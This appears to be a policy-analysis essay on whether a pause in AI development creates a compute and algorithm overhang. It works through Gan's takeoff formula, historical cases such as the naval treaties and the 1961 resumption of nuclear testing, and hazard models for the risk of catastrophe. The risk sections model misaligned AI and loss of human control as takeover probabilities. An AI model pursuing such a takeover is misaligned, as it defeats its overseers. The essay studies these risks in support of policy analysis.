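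A pause also interrupts the feedback loops through which each model affects the development of the next. A frightening new ability can slow progress if it turns governments or the public against AI, but AI Impacts thinks the loops speed up progress on balance, so interrupting them makes it harder for capabilities to catch up fully.

### A formula for the catch-up

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a way to calculate how much time developers would recover. The model covers the takeoff period, the time from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second.

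Compute grows exponentially, whatever the developer does:

K(t) = K₀ × e^(Gt)

Here t is the time in months, and G is set so that compute doubles every six months. The developer spends a share x of its compute on capability research, which is one half at full speed. Capability then rises at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

The term φ(F) measures how productive research is with help from a model of capability F. In Gan's scenario, φ(F) rises tenfold over the takeoff period. The exponent ε determines how strongly research speed responds to compute. With ε = 1/2, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed. So if compute doubles every six months, research capacity, (xK)^ε, doubles every twelve months, which is a monthly growth rate of γ = (ln 2)/12.

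To get from F = 0 to F = 1, the developer has to do a fixed amount of research, whenever it starts. Rearranging the equation shows this, because all the capability terms go on one side and all the time terms on the other:

dF/φ(F) = (xK₀)^ε × e^(γt) dt

Without a pause, the takeoff period in Gan's scenario lasts T₀ = 18 months. Research capacity rises to 2.83 times its starting level in that time, and the total research done equals about 31.7 months of work at the starting capacity.

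Now suppose the developer pauses for δ months at the start of the takeoff period. The same amount of research remains, but the developer resumes with e^(γδ) times as much research capacity. The new length of the takeoff period, T′, therefore satisfies

e^(γδ) × (e^(γT′) − 1) = e^(γT₀) − 1

and solving for T′ gives

T′ = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γT₀) − 1) × e^(−γδ)]

In this scenario, a 12-month pause doubles research capacity and shortens the takeoff period, T′, to about 11.2 months. The pause and takeoff together last 23.2 months, so AI surpasses the top experts 5.2 months later than it would have without a pause. The delay would have been 12 months if progress had resumed at the old rate, and zero with a full leap. Developers therefore recover a little over half of the lost year.

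### Longer pauses and slower chip growth

The length of the pause affects the formula's result only through the compute that accumulates during the pause. The table applies the formula to several cases, in all of which compute resumes doubling every six months after the restart. The last column shows how long capability takes to rise from F = 1/2 to F = 1.

| Pause | Compute at the restart | Research capacity at the restart | Takeoff period | Second half of the rise |
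|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or any length with compute frozen | unchanged | unchanged | 18 months | 2.9 months |
| Any length, compute only doubles | 2 times | 1.4 times | 14.4 months | 2.5 months |
| 1 year, doubling every 6 months | 4 times | 2 times | 11.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 2 years, doubling every 6 months | 16 times | 4 times | 6.5 months | 1.4 months |
| 5 years, chip sales flat | 5.6 times | 2.4 times | 9.9 months | 1.9 months |
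| 5 years, doubling every 9 months | 100 times | 10 times | 2.9 months | 3 weeks |
| 5 years, doubling every 6 months | 1,024 times | 32 times | 1 month | 1 week |

The one-year takeoff period follows from Gan's result of a 5.2-month delay. The two-year figure appears in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same formula to calculate how fast a country could complete the takeoff period if it secretly broke a treaty. The other pause lengths and growth rates are calculations from the formula, not Gan's results.

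A five-year pause with flat chip sales leads to a more gradual rise in capabilities than a two-year pause during a chip boom. If the stock of chips grew 6-fold to 100-fold over five years and each developer kept its share, takeoff after the restart would last roughly 3 to 10 months.

The one-month figure in the last row is far outside the range for which Gan set up the model. In the scenario, compute grows 8-fold over an ordinary takeoff period. Here it has grown more than a thousandfold before the takeoff period begins, and nobody knows whether the square-root rule holds over such a range. Developers would also have to produce several generations of models in one month, which is about as long as a single large training run takes today. The row does show that the formula puts no lower limit on the length of the takeoff period.

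### How much depends on the inputs

Gan describes the scenario's numbers as judgements, not estimates. The 18-month figure comes from Lifland and colleagues, who chose it for a worked example and were highly uncertain about it. Published forecasts from the same group's computer model, the AI Futures Model, have medians between 9 and 18 months but 90th percentiles between 3.6 and 15.5 years.

A slower takeoff would let developers recover more of the time lost to the pause. If the full-speed takeoff period lasted 36 months, a one-year pause would shorten it to 26 months and delay its end by only 2 months. If it lasted 9 months, the pause would shorten it to about 5 months and delay its end by about 8 months. The extra compute accumulated during the pause makes every later month of research more productive, so developers gain more from it when takeoff is longer.

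For the same reason, a late pause allows less catch-up. At full speed, capability in Gan's scenario reaches the halfway point after about 15 months. If developers paused there for a year, they would then complete the second half in 1.5 months instead of 2.9, but the takeoff period would still end 10.6 months late.

Gan's square-root rule may understate the effect of compute. The forum post *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* describes simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Model, in which a company's research compute falls to a tenth and stays there. The company then takes about 6 times as long to get through the takeoff period, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times, compared with about 3.2 times as long under Gan's rule. In the simulations, the compute for experiments, for AI systems that do research, and for final training runs all shrinks together.

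If research speed responds as strongly to an increase in compute as to a cut, the sixfold figure implies ε of about 0.78. With the other inputs unchanged, a one-year pause would then shorten the takeoff period from 18 months to 9.6 months instead of 11.2. A five-year pause would shorten it to about 1–8 months instead of 3–10. But the simulations tested only cuts, and each extra chip might add less research speed than the last.

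The formula also assumes that the pause starts as soon as AI can automate software engineering. Median forecasts for this milestone among Lifland and colleagues range from 2027 to 2030, so a treaty signed soon could well freeze AI below it. Developers would then have to reach the milestone after the restart before the formula applied. In *AI 2040*, by contrast, the full pause begins when AI is at about the level of top human experts. Gan's takeoff period ends at that level, so the formula cannot predict how fast AI would go from there to superintelligence.

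### A steep climb from the first day

In Gan's model, research speeds up on the day of the restart, but capability does not jump that day. The chips and methods stored up during the pause raise capability only after developers have used compute.

*how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* explains why this holds for methods as well as chips. Many models of AI progress calculate "effective" training compute by multiplying all the operations ever used for training by the efficiency of today's methods. A discovery then improves every past training run, which cannot happen in reality. The post instead multiplies the operations a developer uses at each moment by the efficiency of its methods at that moment, then sums the results over time, so a better method makes only future training more valuable.

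The climb could still be steep. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a developer's effective training compute was growing tenfold a year before the pause. During the pause, its stock of chips grows tenfold and its methods become ten times as efficient. When training resumes, the developer adds effective compute a hundred times as fast as before. It reaches ten times its pre-pause total in about two weeks and a hundred times in about five months. At the old growth rate, these increases would have taken one year and two years, respectively.

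After the restart, developers could immediately give their existing models more reinforcement learning, and the first gains could appear within weeks. A model trained from scratch would take longer, since the developer would have to finish a large training run and then test the result.

People outside the companies might therefore see modest improvements at first, then a release far more capable than any before it. A company that had secretly trained a model during the pause could announce it on the day the pause ended, which would look like a jump even though the capability already existed.

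### What would slow the climb

A hundred times as many chips would not necessarily make a training run a hundred times faster, because each training step starts from the result of the last, and more chips shorten a step only up to a point. Developers would probably use many of the extra chips to train larger models or run more experiments at once, and those experiments take time to design and interpret.

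New data centres take time to build. The four-month record does not apply to the largest sites, and Finke gives 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site. Developers could start with the chips they had used to serve customers during the pause, but a site built to serve customers may need faster connections between chips before it can host a large training run.

If the pause had a fixed end date, construction might not delay developers, because they could have data centres ready on the first day. If it ended when some condition was met, at a time nobody could predict, developers would probably do more of the building afterwards. That would mostly postpone the rise in capabilities, and the rise could be steeper if chips kept arriving during construction.

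Lost experience would make the rise in capabilities less steep. A cautious team that was out of practice would train models of intermediate sizes first, fixing problems at each stage. If it needed two intermediate runs of two months each, its largest run would start at least four months later. A team worried about its rivals might skip the intermediate runs and risk an expensive failure.

Intermediate models would also have helped with the research. In Gan's scenario, research becomes ten times as productive over the takeoff period because better models assist with it. After a restart, developers still have to build those better models one after another. Gan's equation treats this as a smooth process in which each small gain in capability immediately speeds up the next. In practice, a new model helps only once it is trained, tested and in use. These delays would matter most when the formula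 predicts a takeoff period of a few months or less.

Chip supply could also tighten after the first surge. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* uses the working assumption that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds a year to the time it needs to obtain more. If compute stopped growing entirely at the restart, the takeoff period in Gan's scenario would last 15.8 months instead of 11.2 after a one-year pause, and 7.9 months instead of 6.5 after a two-year pause. After a five-year pause with compute doubling every six months, it would still last about one month, because developers would already have nearly all the compute they needed.

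Companies can also increase training compute by giving training a larger share of the chips they already have. Epoch AI estimates that frontier companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years this way. In Gan's formula, a developer that went from using half of its compute for capability research to using all of it would speed up research by about 40%. It would also lose its revenue from customers, so few companies would do this for long.

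### What would quicken it

Gan's formula leaves out any methods that researchers discover during the pause. In the formula, research productivity depends only on the capability of existing models, which stays fixed while nobody trains new ones.

Stored methods would have their largest effect early in the takeoff period, when progress is slowest. In the scenario, developers at full speed need about 15 of the 18 months to cover the first half of the capability range. If they learned enough during a one-year pause to cover that half almost immediately after the restart, the whole takeoff period would last little more than the 3.4 months needed for the second half, far less than the 11.2 months the formula gives. Nobody knows how far a year of stored research would take them, but misjudging this could easily matter more than misjudging the number of chips.

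An older forum post, *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, uses a different model and reaches a similar conclusion. It compares several kinds of overhang and finds that stored software efficiency affects takeoff speed most, because there is a lot of it and developers can use it up quickly. Reducing one overhang also tends to increase some of the others. The model is illustrative, so it is better evidence for the ranking of these effects than for any particular takeoff speed.

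Lifland and colleagues point out that, besides saving up training data, companies could keep finding ways to run existing models with less compute during a pause. A company could then run more AI researchers on the same chips from the first day after the restart. They also say that the unused compute built up under an international agreement could lead to "a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves".

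How much the extra AI researchers would achieve depends on whether they had enough compute to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, includes a calculation that uses a figure from American manufacturing for how easily machines can replace workers. If AI research works the same way, even unlimited AI labour could make software progress only about six times as fast as today, with diminishing returns as it approached that limit.

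The sixfold limit applies to today's amount of compute. In a standard version of the formula that reproduces it, the speed of research is

(½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.4

Compute and labour are both set to 1 at today's levels. As labour grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero, leaving a maximum speed of 5.7 times the amount of compute. This maximum rises in proportion to the chips available for research, so a hundredfold increase in chips during a pause would raise it to about 570 times today's speed.

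A long pause could therefore allow a runaway acceleration that a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this possibility for a deal that collapses into a race. The acceleration would require both a large reserve of chips and AI systems good enough to do most of the research. If chip sales stayed flat for five years, the limit in the formula would be about 32 times today's speed. If a treaty capped growth in the stock of chips at 10% a year, the limit would be about 9 times today's speed.

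## Have other technologies surged when limits on them ended?

The formulas that predict a steep climb after an AI pause assume that developers can quickly use whatever built up while training was limited. Older technologies offer a rough check on that assumption, and most of them did not surge when limits on them ended. A search through several hundred graphs of technological progress found one partial example of such a surge, in record-breaking cars. Two agreements between rival states are closer to an AI pause, and their endings had different results. When the naval limits of the 1920s and 1930s ended, Britain started new battleships on the first legal day, but its naval spending grew more slowly than its spending on the army and air force, which the treaties had never limited. When the nuclear test moratorium ended in 1961, testing surged within weeks.

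### Several hundred graphs

In December 2023, Jeffrey Heninger searched on behalf of AI Impacts for overhangs in technologies other than AI. He treated each technology as dependent on some important input, as cars depend on engines and large structures on steel. He counted a case as an overhang if something external, such as a war or a law, stopped the technology while its input kept improving, and the better input then made the technology improve faster than before.

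Heninger used two datasets. One has 135 entries, most of which track a product's cost and the quantity produced over time. The other has 21 case studies of technologies that AI Impacts had examined for sudden jumps. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

Many of the graphs had no clear trend, and many others showed a pause followed by growth at the same speed or slower. Optical cable capacity did stall and then leap back to trend, but the stall came from the technology itself. The next generation of cable needed three simultaneous design changes, while earlier generations had mostly needed one. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast growth as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another.

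The clearest case of a complete ban followed by a complete reversal was Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933. American industry improved a great deal in those years, and distillers abroad kept working, so alcohol might have become much cheaper once it was legal again. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price, but Heninger could not find data on production costs.

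Heninger concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, though he still thought an overhang plausible enough to consider. His evidence is weaker than the number of graphs suggests. A graph can test for an overhang only if something external interrupted the technology while its input kept improving, and he does not say how many of the pauses he saw met this condition. He discusses only a handful of external limits in any detail.

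### Faster cars

The land speed record, the highest speed reached by a vehicle on land over a kilometre or a mile, is a partial exception. It rose steadily through the 1920s and 1930s, then stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Drivers set no new record until 1947 and made no significant progress until 1963. Over the next two years the record rose extremely fast, almost to where the pre-war trend would have put it, and then stalled again.

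The jet engine explains the surge. Engineers developed it for military aircraft during World War II, and private buyers could not easily get one until after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958. A jet-powered car first took the land speed record in 1963. Racing teams bought almost none of the world's jet engines, so engine makers had no reason to slow development when record attempts stopped.

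Few people had much money to spend on the land speed record, and even the most expensive cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. Heninger suspects that in a more important field somebody would have fitted a jet engine sooner, making progress more continuous. But that reasoning applies only when nobody has forbidden the technology. A treaty could hold back even AI developers with far more money than any racing team. Once it ended, they would be unlikely to wait five years to use the better input.

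### Warships after 1936

A commenter on the survey suggested navies as a better comparison, since rival powers had agreed to limit them. Heninger then looked at the total tonnage of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011. The United States seemed to show an overhang from the years between the world wars, and perhaps Italy did too, but the other great powers did not.

Heninger soon stopped trusting the figures. The blogger who writes Naval Gazing, a site on naval history, persuaded him that they mixed warships with support vessels and active ships with reserves, and were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. *Power at Sea* (Crisher and Souva, 2014) presents a dataset for exactly these years and describes it as covering active warships. If Heninger used this dataset, the dispute is about how well it fits that description. An update, *Power at sea 2.0* (2026), could help someone repeat the comparison,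 but tonnage alone would not show why a country was building warships.

The Washington Naval Treaty, reproduced in the Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited the total tonnage of each party's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the parties also agreed not to start building any for ten years from 12 November 1921, a pause that became known as the battleship holiday. In the London treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, they agreed not to start building replacements from 1931 to 1936.

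Japan ended the treaty. Its planners had calculated that they needed 70% of an enemy's naval strength to win in home waters, according to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), and the treaty gave them 60% of the American or British total. Two years' notice would end the treaty for everyone, on 31 December 1936 at the earliest. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline, according to the UK Parliament's record of the treaty, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1922). That was less than 13 years after the signing, not at the end of a "24-year period" as Finke writes. Time reported that the whole world had long expected the notice.

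The limits on total tonnage therefore lapsed for everyone on the same day, but the parties did not all begin building on that day:

| Navy | Washington limit on capital ships | New battleships started around the end of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 tons | *North Carolina*, October 1937 |
| British Empire | 525,000 tons | Two on 1 January 1937, three more by July |
| Japan | 315,000 tons | *Yamato*, November 1937 |
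| France | 175,000 tons | *Richelieu*, 1935 |
| Italy | 175,000 tons | Two of the *Littorio* class, 1934 |

France and Italy had special permission to start replacing old ships from 1927, and both were building before the general lapse. Some limits also survived it. A second London treaty, signed in 1936 without Japan and due to run until the end of 1942, kept the maximum of 35,000 tons per battleship. It lowered the gun limit to 14 inches, but this would return to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers refused to conform by April 1937, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. The signatories also promised to tell one another what they planned to build, and could exceed the limits if an outsider did. Japan, which was not bound by the treaty, gave the *Yamato* 18-inch guns and a displacement of more than 60,000 tons.

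Britain had planned to start building new battleships on the first legal day. Its designers began work on a new class in 1933, because ships started in January 1937 would need to be ordered by the middle of 1936 (Naval Gazing, *The King George V class*). In July 1936, the navy minister, Samuel Hoare, told Parliament that builders would lay two keels at the earliest moment the treaty allowed (Ashburton Guardian, *Naval Building*, 1936). On New Year's Day 1937, one yard began the *King George V* and another began the *Prince of Wales* (Evening Post, *Two New Battleships*, 1937).

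The shared date led to an immediate start, but the new battleships took years to complete. Navypedia lists the first of the five as complete in December 1940 and the last in August 1942. After the long break in battleship building, the navy could not simply order more, because Britain had only a few pits for assembling the largest gun turrets, enough for about two ships a year, according to another article from Naval Gazing (2019). A late change to the design of one turret also delayed the first ships by nine months, and the extra work for overstretched designers may have contributed to the serious turret faults that crews later met in battle.

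### Catching up or preparing for war?

Shipbuilding rose steeply in the late 1930s, but so did most other military production. Japan had invaded Manchuria, Hitler had taken power in Germany, and Italy had attacked Abyssinia. Britain would probably have built more ships in those years even if no treaty had been about to expire.

British spending can help separate the two effects because the naval treaties did not limit the army or the air force. ibiblio's *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of the British official history, gives annual spending on equipment for each service. The naval limits applied throughout the year to March 1936, and the tonnage limits and the holiday had ended before the year to March 1938 began.

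| Service | Year to March 1936 | Year to March 1938 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | £29.6 million | £63.2 million | 2.1 times |
| Army | £12.5 million | £44.3 million | 3.5 times |
| Air force | £18.6 million | £66.0 million | 3.5 times |

The navy grew slowest, though it should have grown fastest if the end of the limits had been the main cause of the increase. The comparison is rough, since the navy had started in better condition than the air force and the government gave air defence priority. Even so, the main restraint on the navy after 1936 was money. The Admiralty wanted a fleet that could face Germany and Japan at the same time, but the Treasury repeatedly refused to pay for it.

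Some of the total was catch-up building. Hardly anyone had built battleships for more than a decade, so the existing ones were all aging at the same time. British planners expected seven battleships, 24 cruisers and 83 destroyers to be past their replacement age by 1942. In January 1936, the government approved a schedule for starting ten new battleships over five years, according to Navy General Board. Without the holiday, some of this work would have been spread over the previous decade.

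Some contemporaries thought the money went to the wrong ships. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Neither Navy Was Ready* (1981) quotes a 1938 warning from the naval writer Russell Grenfell that Britain had started far more battleships and heavy cruisers than it needed in European waters. The Admiralty did not substantially expand its anti-submarine forces until 1939. Britain's merchant shipyards had also been shrinking since the First World War, so one input to a naval build-up had declined while the limits were in force.

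The commenter who suggested navies was thinking of a later and larger surge, in American aircraft carriers during the Second World War. By his count, which treats a small escort carrier as 0.3 of a large one, carrier strength grew more than eightfold. He also pointed out that aircraft had improved greatly while the treaties limited ships, just as chips might improve while a pause limits training. Another commenter replied that the United States built those carriers because it was at war, and would not have had more than 30 large carriers in 1945 if there had been neither treaties nor a war. The reply is convincing about the number of ships, but the first commenter's point about aircraft still stands, because better planes made each carrier far more useful than it would have been in 1922.

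Naval Gazing also doubts that the treaties stopped many ships from being built. It argues that the British and American governments would not have paid for another naval arms race in the 1920s, and that the treaty limits may even have protected the navies from budget cuts by giving them a target to build up to. If so, there was little suppressed demand that could cause a surge when the treaties ended. By contrast, an AI pause would hold back companies that already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year and want to train larger models.

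### Nuclear tests after 1961

The best example of a fast restart between rivals is the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, which Heninger's survey does not cover. On 31 October 1958, the United States stopped testing on the understanding that the Soviet Union would stop too. Testing at the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, stopped that November, according to Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023). The moratorium had no treaty, inspections or end date. At the end of 1959, the United States said it no longer felt bound, but promised to announce any new tests in advance. A few days later, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, pledged not to test unless the West did so first, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

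On 31 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded the first bomb within about two days. By 6 October, it had carried out 18 tests, or about one every two days, according to Papers Past's *New Russian Test Biggest Yet*. On 30 October, it set off the 50-megaton Tsar Bomba, the largest thermonuclear weapon ever made, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

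The United States answered on 15 September with a small underground explosion in Nevada. It needed until April 1962 to begin Operation Dominic, which included large atmospheric tests over the Pacific, according to a government history hosted by ICAAD. The Soviet Union, which had chosen when to resume, therefore led by two weeks in testing of any kind and by about eight months in large atmospheric tests. The nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, compared with 116 in 1958, the busiest year until then.

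The Soviet Union could move so quickly because it had prepared. A week after the announcement, American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders had probably decided to resume testing in late July and that contingency work at the test sites had been going on for many months (U.S. State Department, *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing*, 1961). A Russian account from PRoAtom also dates the final decision to July. On 10 July, Khrushchev told the physicist Andrei Sakharov to build a 100-megaton bomb for a test series due to start in September, according to another page of the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Sakharov's team had a half-strength version ready less than four months later.

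The analysts also described something close to an overhang. Weapons laboratories had kept working during the moratorium, and the Soviet military wanted to test a growing list of things, including missile defences, lighter warheads and possibly weapons already in the stockpile. But the timing was political, and the 100-megaton design had little military use. The Soviet Union was trying to force the West to give way over Berlin, and the analysts thought it resumed testing as a show of strength after milder measures had failed.

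The British government, by contrast, was very reluctant to resume testing, according to Moore's archival study *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, which also found that neither the military nor atomic scientists lobbied strongly for tests. Britain still resumed testing, in partnership with the United States. The end of the shared limit did not make every party eager to race, but even a reluctant power resumed once another great power had.

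### How closely does AI resemble these cases?

A reader of the survey on the AI Impacts site raised the most important objection to applying it to AI. In many technologies the bottleneck is research into the technology itself, so little builds up when that research stops. For AI the bottleneck may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper even if frontier training stopped.

The historical cases fit this objection fairly well. Jet engines kept improving for other customers while attempts at the speed record stopped, and record speeds surged when the attempts resumed. Bomb designers kept working during the test moratorium, which stopped only the explosions, and testing surged when it ended. During the battleship holiday, builders lost their orders and much of their capacity to make turrets and big guns, so new battleships came slowly afterward. A pause that stopped only large training runs,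 while chip makers and researchers carried on, would look more like the test moratorium, while one that also capped chip production and restricted research would look more like the battleship holiday.

Chips fall somewhere between jet engines and gun turrets. Heninger gives weaker demand for chips as one reason to expect less catch-up, but customers would still need them to run existing models.

Heninger's other explanations for the lack of overhangs are less reassuring if a pause ends everywhere at once. One is that governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced it the following year. The second London treaty kept some naval limits in place. This is a good reason to doubt that a full restart would happen, but it doesn't affect how fast progress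 would be if it did. Another explanation is that a ban drives away investors and skilled people. That is more plausible for a young industry with little income than for companies that can keep selling their existing models during the pause.

Several commenters thought that Heninger's examples supported the other side. One argued that nuclear power has an overhang today, because engineers have developed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. This commenter expected that if safety rules were relaxed, the industry would grow slowly while it rebuilt its workforce and factories, then faster. Heninger replied that he had shown the cases that looked most like overhangs and left out the hundreds of graphs that looked nothing like them. Another commenter noted that AI researchers often broke records soon after better hardware made previously impractical methods feasible.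 This is evidence that AI developers can use new compute quickly, though no treaty had been restricting them.

AI also differs from all these technologies because better models help with the research behind their successors, which could make a surge larger. However, a bomb test could use a device that was already built, while a developer with a stock of chips would still have to spend weeks or months training a model. The 1961 surge in bomb tests is therefore better evidence about how soon developers would start training than about how soon they would have a more capable model.

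There are so few cases that a single new one could change the conclusion. Both agreements between rival states also broke down as relations worsened, so it is hard to tell how much of the later activity came from the end of the limits and how much from the quarrel that ended them. One commenter suggested checking whether output of products that use important patented inputs jumps when the patents expire. Patents expire on dates known in advance, for all competitors at once and usually in peacetime, so researchers could use them to test the effect of a shared end date many times.

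## Is a faster rise after a pause more dangerous than steady progress?

A fast rise in AI capability is probably more dangerous than a slow rise between the same two levels, because people have less time to notice and fix problems. But a pause also adds time before the rise, so a pause followed by a fast rise could still be safer than no pause. In the only model here that quantifies this, a one-year pause in which nobody learns anything slightly lowers the risk of catastrophe if speed adds no danger, and slightly raises it if danger grows with speed. Fairly modest progress in safety research during that year would make the pause worthwhile in both cases. Nobody has measured how speed affects the danger, so the evidence consists of arguments and a model whose inputs are judgements.

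### The case for gradual progress

Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that safety depends on feedback, in which researchers test a model, correct any misbehavior and test again. When progress is gradual, each model is only a little stronger than the last, and researchers can use models they have already tested to help check the new one. After a sudden jump, they face a system far more capable than any they trust, with little time before the next one arrives. Belrose attributes almost all of the risk of catastrophic misalignment (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) to such jumps, and thinks even partly discontinuous progress is much riskier than smooth progress.

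On this view, a pause does damage both while it lasts, because researchers can only study old models, and when it ends, because they have to rush. Belrose expected chips' performance per dollar to double every 2.5 years, a 16-fold increase over ten years. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown much faster than that, so a pause that let this growth continue could create a larger overhang than Belrose feared.

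People who disagree about pausing often accept Belrose's premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed on "the first sufficiently-critical try", and Sam Altman also wants as few one-chance situations as possible. Yudkowsky still wants a halt. He and Belrose disagree about whether feedback from weaker models would be enough to get that try right.

Some of Belrose's other objections do not apply to a global pause, because they depend on some countries staying out, with careless researchers moving to those countries and the governments there trying to leap ahead.

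*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. One is an overhang of compute and algorithms. Bostrom considers the resulting surge riskier than a steadier pace, partly because the world would have missed the chance to live with weaker AI and adapt to it. He does not estimate how likely any of the fourteen is.

AI Impacts also thinks time is most valuable near dangerous capability levels, when researchers have stronger models and a clearer idea of what they are facing. It expects smoother progress to help governments, standard-setters and auditors prepare. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, likewise worries about overhangs that arrive before a civilization has adapted.

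Society would still adapt to AI during a pause. An interview summary by Reed describes a "product overhang", meaning that people use existing models so little that society could spend years learning to use them well, even if nobody trained a new one. Schools, courts and employers could catch up with existing AI in that time, but they could not practise with more capable levels of AI, and after a long pause developers might pass through those levels in months.

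### Danger per month and danger per step

Comparing a pause with no pause also has to include the danger of waiting. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI and divides the danger into two parts. State hazard is the danger AI of a given capability poses for each month it exists. The longer people run a model, the more chances it has to act against their intentions. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more capable AI, per unit of capability gained. It arises because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

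In Gan's model, the hazard in any month is

[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here F is capability, h(F) is state hazard, k(F) is step hazard, dF/dt is the speed of progress, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. If nobody learns anything, S stays at zero. Adding up the hazard over the takeoff period then gives

H = ∫ h(F) / (dF/dt) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Faster progress shrinks the first term because the world spends less time at each level. The second term does not depend on speed. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

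Gan takes the probability at full speed, 75%, from the AI Futures Project. This corresponds to a total hazard H of 1.386, which Gan splits evenly between state and step hazard. Gan also cites much lower estimates. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers found medians of 5 to 10%.

Suppose developers pause for some months at the start and safety research achieves nothing. Since they still cross the same levels afterwards, the step hazard cancels out:

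change in H = months paused × state hazard of the existing AI − state hazard avoided by crossing later levels faster

In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period adds only 0.028, because AI is not yet very dangerous. Compute quadruples during the year, so developers pass more quickly through the later, more dangerous levels, which subtracts 0.201. The net change is −0.173, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 points, to about 70%.

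The pause lowers the risk only because compute accumulated, which is the opposite of the usual worry about overhang. If compute had stayed frozen, the pause would have added a year of exposure without removing any.

The result depends heavily on when the pause begins. The state hazard of the newest model rises about 250-fold over the 18-month takeoff, so waiting adds much more risk later on. A one-year pause in which researchers learn nothing raises the risk if it begins after month 12.8. If it began around month 15, the halfway point in capability, Gan's formula would put the probability of catastrophe at about 83%.

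### What if speed itself is dangerous?

All of this assumes that gaining one unit of capability is equally dangerous at any speed. If developers go twice as fast, the monthly danger from capability gains doubles, but they need only half as many months, so the total stays the same. Gan acknowledges that catch-up could add risk if doubling the speed more than doubled the monthly danger, and calls this "the overhang worry".

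Belrose's feedback argument gives a reason to expect that. A developer that starts training the next model before anyone has properly examined the last one has less knowledge to work from than a slower developer would.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses an exponent, ζ, to describe how the hazard depends on the speed of progress. The hazard per month is proportional to speed^ζ, so the hazard per unit of technological progress is proportional to speed^(ζ − 1). If ζ = 1, as Gan assumes, the hazard per unit of progress doesn't depend on speed. Faster progress makes each unit of progress more dangerous if ζ is above 1 and safer if it is below 1.

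An exponent below 1 is possible because some safeguards cover many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for new diseases, which protects against every biology experiment under way at the time. A system for detecting misuse of AI might cover several new models. Each laboratory needs its own set of other safeguards, such as safety equipment.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner generally favour faster technological progress. They argue that a world that stands still under any constant danger eventually suffers a catastrophe, and that richer societies spend more on safety. In the abstract of the newer version (2025), they write that the growth rate with the lowest total risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, uses the paper to argue against slowing down, but it also quotes a passage saying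 that faster growth increases the risk from new experiments if hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The paper is about technology in general and does not estimate ζ for AI.

In Gan's scenario, developers cross the first levels of capability after the one-year pause twice as fast as they would have without it, and the last levels about 1.35 times as fast. If the danger of each level grew in proportion to speed (ζ = 2), the faster pace would add about 0.29 of step hazard. This would outweigh the net saving of 0.173 and raise the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 78%. The two effects balance when ζ is about 1.6.

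The table extends the comparison to longer pauses, all of which begin at the start of the takeoff period and produce no learning. The 75% and 70% risks are Gan's results, and the others are calculated from Gan's formulas.

| Pause | Speed compared with no pause, first and last levels | Risk if speed adds no danger per level | Risk if danger per level grows in proportion to speed |
|---|---|---|---|
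| None | 1 and 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 1 year, compute grows 4-fold | 2 and 1.35 | 70% | 78% |
| 5 years, compute frozen | 1 and 1 | 78% | 78% |
| 5 years, compute grows 5.6-fold | 2.4 and 1.5 | 72% | 81% |
| 5 years, compute grows 100-fold | 10 and 4.2 | 63% | 97% |

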